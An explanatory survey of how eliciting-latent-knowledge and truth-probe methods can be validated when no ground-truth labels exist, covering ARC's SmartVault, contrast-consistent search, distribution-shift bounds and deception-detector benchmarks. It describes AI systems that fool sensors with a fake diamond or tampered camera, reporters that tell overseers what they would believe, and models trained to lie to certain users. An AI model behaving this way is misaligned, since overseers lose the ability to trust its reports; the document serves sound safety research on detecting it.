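# Validating latent knowledge methods when no ground-truth labels exist

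## Reading out what a model knows, and where the readings cannot be checked

Latent knowledge is information that an AI model holds internally, whether or not its outputs state it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of extracting that information when nobody can rely on the model's ordinary answers. An elicitation method is any procedure meant to do this, such as phrasing the question a certain way, training the model to report what it knows, or using a small classifier to read the model's internal numbers. Researchers test these methods on questions with known answers, but they most want to use them where nobody knows the answer.

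The problem arises in ordinary language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These models learn to predict text, and developers then usually train them further on human ratings of their answers. Neither step directly rewards truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. The model may still represent the right answer internally, since information about what is true helps with many prediction tasks.

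### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI), explains the problem using the example of a diamond in a vault. The vault, called the SmartVault, has a camera and too many actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The system contains a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of this predicted footage without having to understand the actions behind it. Another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage would rate highly.

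The search cannot distinguish a plan that keeps the diamond safe from one that only makes the camera show a safe diamond. A plan might end with a fake on the pedestal or a tampered camera, and the footage would look just as good. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the fake or the tampering somewhere in its computation.

Christiano and colleagues give no formal definition of what it means for the predictor to "know" the answer to a question, but they describe it informally. The question concerns something definite in the outside world that affects what the camera shows. Some feature of the network's computation tracks that thing, and the tracking is part of why the predictions come out right. They also consider only what they call narrow elicitation, meaning questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who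 saw what happened. For example, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" has a clear answer if someone has quietly swapped the chair for a copy. They leave aside questions that may not have a clear answer, such as whether an object that a machine built from scratch counts as a real strawberry.

One could extract the predictor's knowledge by adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on scenes in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering it attempts is easy to spot, so people can label what happened with confidence. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI makes plans that people cannot follow.

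Training might produce either of two different reporters. Suppose the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in terms like "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator answers by finding the diamond's position in the predictor's terms and converting it into the person's terms. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every training scene, so they get the same training score. If a plan leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

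In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the report's terms to describe models whose outputs follow what an evaluator can observe while their internal features track the facts more closely.

### Activations and probes

Christiano and colleagues analyzed this problem theoretically, in the worst case. Burns and colleagues instead ran experiments on existing models, looking for knowledge in the models' activations.

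Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, computing a list of numbers for each token at each layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) read the activations at the final full stop of a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France.", because by then the model can draw on the whole sentence.

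A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the products and squash the sum into a value between 0 and 1. For example, in a model with two activations per token instead of 4,096, "Paris is in France" might give (2, 1) and "Paris is in Australia" might give (0, 1). If training produces the weights 1.5 and −1, the sums are 2 and −1. The usual squashing function, the sigmoid, turns these into about 0.88 and 0.27, so the probe rates the first statement as probably true and the second as probably false. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which is why researchers speak of "truth directions".

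*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks, and credits Azaria and Mitchell with extending it in 2023 to the truthfulness of statements in language models.

The probe in the toy example learned from statements that somebody had marked true or false. This is supervised elicitation, and the marks are ground-truth labels, which are correct answers that researchers get from a source other than the method they are testing. Unsupervised elicitation trains without such labels, so it has to rely on something else. Burns and colleagues used the fact that a clear-cut question cannot have both "yes" and "no" as its answer.

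Their method starts from contrast pairs. A contrast pair is two copies of a question that differ only in the answer attached:

- Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes
- Is 22 + 59 = 237? No

One of the two copies must be true, and the researcher need not know which. The model processes both, and the researcher records the activations at the end of each. The copies differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the wording, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and did the same for the "No" copies. They then minimized a loss function to find a direction along which the two copies in each pair get confident, opposite scores, a method they called contrast-consistent search. Averaged over five language models and ten datasets, the resulting probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models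 directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A supervised probe, which Burns and colleagues treated as a ceiling, gave 83.7%.

Unsupervised elicitation does not require probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes a model on its own labels, chosen to fit together as a single concept. The researchers used it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, the assistant scored about as well as a counterpart trained on production-grade human labels, though it scored lower on mathematics and code.

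Easy-to-hard transfer lies between the supervised and unsupervised approaches. Researchers train on easy questions with labels and hope the result holds on harder ones. In one experiment in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to worked solutions of school mathematics problems. The reporter in the SmartVault also depends on this kind of transfer.

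### What an AUROC is

The scores a probe gives are usually graded by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The measure has long been used in medicine, where *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains it as the probability that a randomly drawn patient with a disease scores above a randomly drawn healthy person.

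An AUROC near 0 means that the method separates true from false almost perfectly but reverses the two. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain statements like the one about Paris and France. From the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B onwards, it was nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind, but in layers 4 to 10 it had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia."

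Unsupervised probes have a related problem, because contrast pairs give an axis but don't show which end is "true". Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used a labelled validation set to decide, flipping a probe if its AUROC there fell below 0.5. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two readings scored better. So even a method that trains without labels tends to need some labels before anyone can use or grade it.

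How impressive a score is depends on what else could have produced it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes, which read a model's activations, with classifiers that see only a statement's wording. When both were trained on statements comparing the sizes of numbers and tested on Spanish-to-English translations, the probes reached an accuracy of 0.97. The classifiers reached 0.49, no better than chance, so word patterns cannot explain the probes' result.

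A recent experiment shows why such readings would be useful. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models judge proposed answers to mathematics, science and trivia questions. A linear probe trained under the wording "Is the proposed answer correct?" had an AUROC of 0.815. When the wording changed to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the probe's AUROC fell to 0.650, and the models' own yes-or-no verdicts were only slightly better at 0.665. The researchers then found the few directions along which activations shift when only the instructions change, and removed them from the probe. Its AUROC on the negated question rose to 0.802. The probe could therefore recover something close to the original judgment even when the models' stated verdicts had become unreliable. But the researchers could establish this only because their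 benchmarks included correct answers, and every other score above depends on correct answers too.

### Three groups of questions

Some questions are easy to check. Burns and colleagues give the examples "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" and "Are cats mammals?", which a person can check in seconds with a calculator or an encyclopaedia. Most benchmarks consist of such questions because anyone can collect thousands of labels for them.

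Other questions have labels that arrive late or are expensive to get. A laboratory can find out whether a newly designed protein folds into the shape the model predicts, but perhaps only after months of work. Finding out whether a drug reduces deaths from heart disease over ten years takes a large trial and ten years. Ground truth for these questions exists in principle, and sometimes a small amount of it is available.

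The last group contains questions that nobody can check now. Both examples come from Christiano and colleagues:

- Is the diamond still in the vault, after a plan that no human can follow and that was good enough to fool every sensor?
- Is the complicated factory that AI systems are building in Tanzania making tiny drones that will try to kill everyone?

These are plain questions about physical objects, and each has a definite answer. They differ from questions that lack a label because they have no settled answer, such as the political value statements that Canavan and colleagues mixed into one of their datasets.

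If the theft is crude, a person can walk into the vault and look at the stone, so the question belongs with the merely expensive ones. The hard case is a plan that exploits something inspectors do not know to look for. The owner also needs the answer before choosing the plan, so an inspection afterwards may come too late. Christiano and colleagues considered adding cameras and more attentive observers. They thought it sensible to have many independent sensors, but expected the approach to fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they disliked the prospect of people having to install ever more sensors against their own system. The grouping can also change over time, because better instruments or better science can make an uncheckable question checkable.

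Elicitation methods are mainly wanted for the uncheckable questions. People already know that cats are mammals, so they don't need a probe to find out. A trustworthy reading on the drug would save money and years, and the trial would eventually show whether the reading was right. With the factory, the reading might be the only evidence apart from the AI systems' own word, and people would have to decide based on it. But nobody can compute an accuracy or an AUROC on such questions, since both require the answers. Mallen and colleagues write that experiments in domains where human experts really do struggle are impractical, because there would be no ground truth to measure progress against. They instead used questions with known answers and let the hardest quarter of each dataset stand in for the questions people cannot answer.

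The validation gap is the difference between the questions on which researchers can score a method and the questions on which they want to trust it. The gap matters more if performance changes a lot from one kind of question to another, and there is some evidence that it does, even among questions with known answers. Canavan and colleagues note that the usual test sets are probably easier than real tasks. In many of them, truth is the most conspicuous feature, true and false examples are equally common, and the model is able to answer every question. They built datasets that lacked one or another of these properties, and none of the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods they tested performed reliably well. They could measure the drop because their held-out test set had ground-truth labels. They point out that such labels would not exist for real tasks beyond human ability.

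## The inference from questions that can be checked to questions that cannot

Anyone who trusts an elicitation method on an uncheckable question because it did well on checkable ones is making an inference. Written out, it has three steps:

1. The method scores well on checkable questions.
2. Its accuracy depends on features that checkable and uncheckable questions share.
3. So the method will score well on uncheckable questions.

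Researchers can measure whether step 1 holds. The result depends on which checkable questions they pick, as the drop in scores on Canavan and colleagues' harder datasets showed. But anyone who doubts a score can collect more labels and repeat the test.

A test score can't establish step 2, because it measures how often a method's answers match the labels, not how the method arrived at them. Even if step 2 is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. In the SmartVault, footage of a diamond on the pedestal appears both in ordinary scenes and in scenes with a convincing fake. A reporter that relies on this shared feature gets the fake wrong, because in those scenes the footage no longer shows whether the diamond is present. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the shared features relate to the truth in the same way on both kinds of question. Most of the disagreement is about whether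 anything can support that premise.

The same difficulty comes up beyond probes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses training AI research agents on tasks that people can supervise and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks that people judge badly. The paper points out that this requires predicting how the agents will generalize, since nobody can evaluate the hard tasks directly.

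### What makes a question checkable

In machine learning, test data often differ from the data in real use. A classifier trained on scans from one hospital may do worse at another, for example because the scanners differ. The problem is worse when validating latent knowledge methods, because a question gets a ground-truth label only if some person can settle it with the instruments and time available. So on every correctly labelled question, the truth matches what a careful person would conclude.

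Three scenes from the vault show the effect:

| Scene | Is the diamond there? | What a careful observer concludes | Can it get a correct label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | No | No | Yes |
| A plan leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No |

A reporter that states the truth and one that states what the observer concludes would give different answers only on a perfect fake, and the test set cannot include a perfect fake with a correct label. Medicine has a related problem called verification bias, which arises when only some of the patients who take a new test later have the definitive one.

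A labeled test set can reveal that a method only repeats popular opinion, because hurried or badly informed people are wrong about many checkable questions. But it cannot distinguish a method that reports the truth from one that reports what the best-informed people would conclude, because those people wrote the labels. Better instruments make some uncheckable questions checkable, but the best available judges may still be wrong about the rest.

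Labelling errors make the problem worse. Suppose the labellers get 5 of 1,000 questions wrong and a human simulator reproduces their answers exactly. The simulator scores 100% against these labels, while a direct translator that always gives the true answer scores 99.5%. Christiano and colleagues note that training would then favour the simulator. They set labelling errors aside in their main argument because the problem remains even if the labels are perfect.

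### ARC's counterexample and the builder-breaker game

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible on its face that training on easy scenes would produce the direct translator. The predictor already has to understand the scene, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions about it. But the human simulator does equally well on those scenes, so the two have the same loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which one training would produce.

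*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* tests training strategies through a game between a builder and a breaker. In each round, the builder proposes a strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people label the data. The builder says which reporter training should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would still find the good reporter. If neither argument works, the builder has to propose a new strategy.

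The breaker must also meet a standard. The model must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong.

The builder could get labels for harder scenes. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then label the footage herself. She might exploit one of a hundred software vulnerabilities that people could think of. An ordinary observer may not think of that one, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer now gets some training questions wrong.

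The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a better observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter matches the operator's labels but still fails if the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The builder can respond by giving the operator AI assistants that do science and teach people what they find. The breaker replies that training assistants to teach people everything the predictor knows may take far more computation than training the predictor itself. With a practical amount of computation, people would not learn some of what the predictor knows, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed people would still fit the labels. Each round adds to the labelled set, but a simulator of better-informed people fits the larger set too.

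The Alignment Research Center's contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals, and its *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexample that defeats them. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage, so its answers vary but don't depend on whether the diamond is real. The centre awarded 32 prizes to proposals it thought overcame all the counterexamples it had previously listed. It also had counterexamples to prize-winning ideas, though some of these needed more pessimistic assumptions about the world.

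Losing this game shows that a strategy can fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Christiano and colleagues chose this severe standard because they worry that a method that works on human-level AI may break soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. People who only want to know how far to trust a probe on today's models may reasonably want a probability, which the game doesn't provide.

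Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the informal argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They draw the training environment as a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which. In their example, an AI weather reporter reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its developers grade its answers. Nobody measures sunshine, so the grades cannot depend directly on whether the sun was shining, even if the AI could infer it from the other readings.

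The theorem states that training an agent on feedback that depends only on its behaviour cannot guarantee that it will be honest, even if all the feedback is correct. The training may instead produce an agent that predicts the result of the evaluation. Like the builder-breaker game, the theorem rules out a guarantee but does not estimate how often training produces such an agent. It also does not apply to strategies that use something other than behaviour, such as the model's internal computation.

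### A thousand checks without an error

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 checkable questions at random, and the method gets every one right. If its true error rate on such questions were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.003, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.3%. With a million checks and no errors, the bound would be about 0.0003%.

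Suppose the direct translator and the human simulator would give different answers on 20% of the uncheckable yes-or-no questions, and that the model knows the right answer to all of them. The method's accuracy on these questions is 100% if it is a direct translator and 80% if it is a human simulator. A method that translates on half of the disputed questions and simulates on the rest would get 90%. All of these methods pass the 1,000 checks, so the checks cannot determine where between 80% and 100% the accuracy lies, and even a million checks would not narrow that range.

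Both reporters are equally likely to pass the checks, so passing does not change the odds between them. Someone who started at even odds should still expect an accuracy of 90%, and someone who was 90% confident in the direct translator should expect 98%. The checks do rule out many other methods, including careless ones and ones that guess, but the remaining uncertainty depends on what people believed about the two reporters before the test.

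The 20% is itself an assumption, because a researcher usually cannot measure how often two hypothetical reporters would disagree. One option is to vary the number and see when the conclusion changes. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* (2026), a paper about using language models to stand in for consumer panels, examines how large an unobserved shift would have to be to reverse a conclusion. In the example here, someone who needs at least 90% accuracy is safe as long as the two reporters differ on no more than 10% of the uncheckable questions, so people can focus their argument on whether the difference is that small.

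The range may also be too optimistic if an AI system chooses the questions. The SmartVault's search for good-looking footage can favour plans on which the two reporters disagree, so disputed questions could be far more common among the selected plans than among plans in general.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Uncheckable questions have no labels, but researchers can still run a method on them and look at its answers. A branch of machine learning studies whether this helps to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data from one source, given labelled data from another.

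Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data cannot be estimated from a labelled source without assumptions about how the two differ. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled source and the unlabelled inputs, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if the assumptions allow just one relation between inputs and labels in the new data. Estimating the accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

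A small example shows why. Suppose 100 checkable statements include 50 true and 50 false ones, and a probe marks 45 of the true ones and 15 of the false ones as true. Its accuracy is 80%. On 100 uncheckable statements, it marks 84 as true. There are two natural ways to explain the increase:

- The probe's marks mean what they did before. A "true" mark was right 45 times out of 60, and a "false" mark 35 times out of 40. On that assumption the probe gets about 63 + 14 = 77 of the new statements right.
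- The probe reacts to true and false statements as it did before, and the new set simply contains more true ones. With 90 true and 10 false statements, it would mark 81 + 3 = 84 as true, and it would get 81 + 7 = 88 right.

Researchers call the first assumption covariate shift and the second label shift. Applied to the same unlabelled data, the first implies an accuracy of 77% and the second 88%. If neither holds, the accuracy could be almost anything. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that it is generally difficult or impossible to tell from unlabelled data which type of shift has occurred.

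Garg and colleagues nevertheless built an estimator that often works. It finds a confidence threshold such that the share of labelled examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. The share of unlabelled examples above the same threshold is then the estimate of the classifier's accuracy on those examples. On new photographs for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, the estimates were off by less than 1 percentage point on average. The errors were much larger when the new images showed kinds of animals or objects missing from the training data, even though the broad categories were the same. On one set of animal images, the average error was about 4 points for familiar kinds and about 11 for new ones. The researchers could measure these errors because they had the true labels, which they had withheld from the estimator.

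Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for a worst case instead of a best estimate. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the original on the labelled data and disagree with it as much as possible on the unlabelled data. The increase in disagreement from the labelled to the unlabelled data is the disagreement discrepancy. Adding it to the original's error on the labelled data, plus a term for sampling error, gives an upper bound on the original's error on the unlabelled data. If the human simulator is the critic in the 1,000-check example, the bound is 0% + 20%, which again gives an accuracy of at least 80%.

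The bound assumes that the true labels disagree with the classifier no more than the critic does. To keep the bound from being too wide to be useful, Rosenfeld and Garg consider only simple critics, which are linear functions of the features the network has already learned. Across 11 image datasets, the more cautious version of the bound held for every shift they tested. Four earlier estimators, designed for accuracy rather than safety, predicted an error at least as large as the true one in only 12% to 30% of ordinary cases. They also overstated accuracy most when the true accuracy was low, which is when a warning would be most useful.

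A tighter version of the bound held in 99% of ordinary cases, but in only 75% of cases where the network had been trained to represent labelled and unlabelled data similarly. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, since such training hides the differences that the critic relies on. Elicitation could have the same problem, because developers might train away whatever would reveal a difference between the easy and the hard questions.

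Training a critic to disagree as much as possible requires a smooth stand-in for the count of disagreements. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the existing stand-ins can miss the critic that disagrees most. Their replacement found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested, so some earlier bounds were probably too tight.

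More recent work still needs assumptions. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers methods that output a set of possible labels guaranteed to contain the right one at a stated rate. It proves that labelled source data and unlabelled new inputs cannot support a useful guarantee for every class without some restriction on how inputs relate to labels in the new data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on estimating performance has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and tries to handle changes in the population and faults in the data together.

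### Whether honesty is the simpler function

The most direct reply to the counterexample is that training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data, and the direct translator may be simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to model how people reason, while the translator only has to find where the predictor stores a few facts and put them into words. If so, the honest translator is the more likely result even before any checks, and a clean test record could justify a good deal of trust.

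Christiano and colleagues considered adding a penalty for complexity to strengthen this tendency. Their counterexample is a predictor that keeps growing while the human model stays the same size. The translation from the predictor's terms into human ones can then get longer without obvious limit, until the penalty favors the simulator. For example, a predictor that represented the world only as atoms would need an elaborate translation to answer how many people are in a room. They found a penalty on computation time more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to run the human reasoning afresh. They could still imagine cases in which that reasoning takes little enough computation for this penalty to favor the simulator too.

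Rosenfeld and Garg offer a principle that supports the optimists: if every reasonably simple function that fits the labelled data implies a low error on the new data, then low error is more likely than a very complicated truth. Their image experiments support it. But the principle helps only if no other simple function fits the labelled data and gives different answers on the new data, and the human simulator might well be such a function. A language model has already learned to predict what people write, so a short function may be enough to read off what people would believe. Rosenfeld and Garg also argue that the true labels are not chosen to defeat the classifier. This is reasonable for photographs but less so for plans that a search has selected because they look good to people.

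Experiments on easy-to-hard transfer provide some evidence about how simple each reporter is in a real model. But they need labels for the hard questions, so they test the simplicity argument only where somebody can check the answer.

### Extrapolation in thermometry

Another reply is that science extrapolates all the time. Nobody can check a new thermometer against the true temperature, because we can measure temperature only with thermometers. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes the circularity. To infer temperature from the length of a mercury column, we need to know how the two are related, but to test that relation we need to know the temperature already. Physicists still developed reliable scales that extend far beyond the range of the first instruments.

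Some early temperature extrapolations went badly wrong. In the 1730s an expedition in Siberia recorded −120 °F because the mercury in its thermometer had frozen, at about −38 °F, and shrunk. Josiah Wedgwood, the potter, measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his scale put the melting point of cast iron near 18,000 °F. The modern figure is a little over 2,000 °F. Physicists could correct such errors by comparing instruments that worked on different principles, such as the expansion of air. They could also break open a thermometer and see that the mercury was solid.

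An elicitation method can fail less visibly than a mercury thermometer. Frozen mercury gave odd readings, which gave people a reason to investigate. A human simulator's errors are by construction the answers a careful person expects, so they give nobody a reason to look further. The freezing point of mercury also had nothing to do with what the physicists could verify, whereas a human simulator becomes unreliable where human judgment does, which is also where its answers can no longer be checked.

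One could try to make the extrapolation more gradual. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model on evaluators of different strength, so that it learns how a good answer changes as the evaluator improves, and then asking it to answer for an ideal evaluator. The researcher can then extrapolate from a trend instead of a single point. But the ideal evaluator is still stronger than any used in training, and the trend could change beyond that range.

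Scientists also have time to correct their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test. They argue that alignment research lacks such safe feedback, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the deployment of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

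The comparison with thermometry therefore fits best where labels arrive late, as in the drug trial, because researchers can adjust how much they trust the next reading after seeing the result. If a probe wrongly indicates that the factory in Tanzania is harmless, the people relying on it may not have a chance to take another reading.

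## Labels of truth and labels of belief

An elicitation method should report what a model internally holds to be true, which differs from the ground truth whenever the model is mistaken. If a model has learned something false, a method that works perfectly will report the falsehood and be scored as wrong against ground-truth labels.

Researchers often call the things a model internally takes to be true its beliefs, although they disagree about what the word requires. A statement can be true or false, and the model may or may not believe it, which gives four cases:

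| | The model believes it | The model does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Paris is in France." | A correct report of an election held after the model's training data ended |
| **False** | "Humans have exactly five senses." (if the model learned the schoolbook version) | "Paris is in Australia." |

A test set labelled for truth does not record whether the model believes each statement. It gives the Paris statement and the election report the same label, although the model believes only one of them. The mistake about the senses and the plain falsehood about Australia also share a label.

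Suppose a test set has 100 statements and the model is wrong about 10 of them. A method that reads the model's beliefs perfectly scores 90%. A classifier that ignores the model and has memorized the facts scores 100%. The classifier ranks higher, even though it can't help with questions nobody has answered yet.

Researchers can reduce this problem by dropping the questions that the model gets wrong. Truth and belief coincide on the remaining questions, so the belief reader now scores 100%. But the classifier does too, so the test doesn't distinguish them. This selection also assumes that the model's ordinary answers show what it believes.

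Even when people want the truth, an elicitation method can give them at most the model's belief on questions they can't check. People also need belief labels to catch a model that states something it doesn't believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, counts a model as accurate when its belief matches the truth and as lying when its response differs from its belief. A model that sincerely claims humans have five senses is therefore inaccurate but honest.

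### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that belief labels are much harder to get than they look. They focus on strategic deception, where an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. To test a detector for this, researchers need transcripts they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper argues that the field doesn't have them, because the right label depends on what the model believes and wants.

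Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog might whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit. Smith and colleagues suspect something similar of a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The model probably carries out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything. A reflex and a plan may have little in common inside the model, so a good detector of plans could miss the reflex and be marked wrong for it.

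Role-play also makes labels uncertain. One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach that nobody else knows about. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK labels the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scenario, and an author doesn't deceive readers by writing a character who lies.

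Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter such prompts in real use. Larger and newer models mostly answered that the prompts were implausible. When Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed who would write them, it often named an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may make a model suspicious, so the reply doesn't show how the model interpreted the scenario while responding to the original prompt.

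In other cases a prompt may change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) that it was Qwen, a rival model. Later they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity. Gemini almost always dropped the characters from MASK when asked this way, but it usually kept claiming to be Qwen. It stopped claiming this if the system prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake. This evidence is only suggestive, because the word "pretend" also signals that there is a pretence to end.

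Researchers can usually find out what a model believes by asking it in several ways and checking that the answers agree. But if a model is maintaining a lie in a conversation, its answers there are not good evidence of what it believes. Researchers have to infer the belief from other conversations, and the Qwen experiment suggests that beliefs may not carry over from one conversation to another.

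### Known falsehoods and the hope of generalization

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. One is to ignore intent and look only for known falsehoods, where the model believes one thing and outputs the opposite. These are much easier to produce than strategic deception. Deception also requires the ability to state known falsehoods, so a detector for them would be useful against deceivers.

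They think this could help, but it doesn't remove the need for belief labels. A wrong answer may come from ignorance, so researchers still have to show that the model knew the answer was wrong. Training could make a model output falsehoods by reflex or teach it that a trigger phrase changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a sentence in a story counts as a falsehood. If a prompt changes the model's belief, the model is no longer stating something it believes to be false.

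Another way around the lack of labels is to train detectors on simple lies and hope they also work on strategic ones. This kind of generalization often works in machine learning. For example, researchers can steer a model's behaviour reasonably well with a direction they derive from a single pair of prompts. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether it works for strategic lies, because a test would need trustworthy examples of strategic deception, though they don't claim that it will fail. A developer who might pause a deployment because of a detector's warning would want evidence that the detector works on such cases, and a detector could generalize without anyone having that evidence.

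### What would count as a belief

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, raise a more basic doubt about whether probes find beliefs. A supervised probe learns to predict the label, so its training statements need labels that nobody disputes. That rules out statements such as "France is hexagonal" or "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase." On the undisputed statements that remain, truth coincides with many other properties:

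- The statement is true and commonly believed.
- The statement is true and easy to verify online.
- The scientific community accepts the statement.

A probe that found any of these properties would do as well on the test as one that found truth. Researchers can add data that separates some of them from truth, but separating them all would require statements that researchers can't label reliably. As with the human simulator, labelling errors could even favour a probe that found "commonly believed" over one that found truth. But the probe only has to find a property that the model already represents, so it doesn't need to simulate anybody.

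Unsupervised probes avoid the labels but have a similar problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that truth is not the only property that passes the consistency test of Burns and colleagues, in which the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. Let *x* be a statement and *P* the property of being commonly believed. Then

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x* or not *P*) = 1

for any statement, because exactly one of the two must hold. If a probe gives "true and commonly believed" a probability of 0.6, it can be perfectly consistent by giving 0.4 to the alternative. Consistency can rule out some properties, but it can't single out truth.

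Even an accurate probe might not reflect the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a person who forecasts stock prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them and buys stocks based on his own forecasts. In the same way, a probe could learn to turn information in the activations into correct answers that the model never uses.

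To rule out such cases, they adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The pattern of activations must carry information about whether a statement is true, the model must use the pattern to do its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. The forecasts based on the uncle's tips fail the second condition. Truth-labelled tests fit poorly with the third, because when a method correctly reads a mistaken belief, they count the reading as an error.

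*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists four criteria for counting a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity (roughly, working the same way across subjects) and use. A representation can meet each criterion to different degrees, so how well it qualifies as a belief is also a matter of degree.

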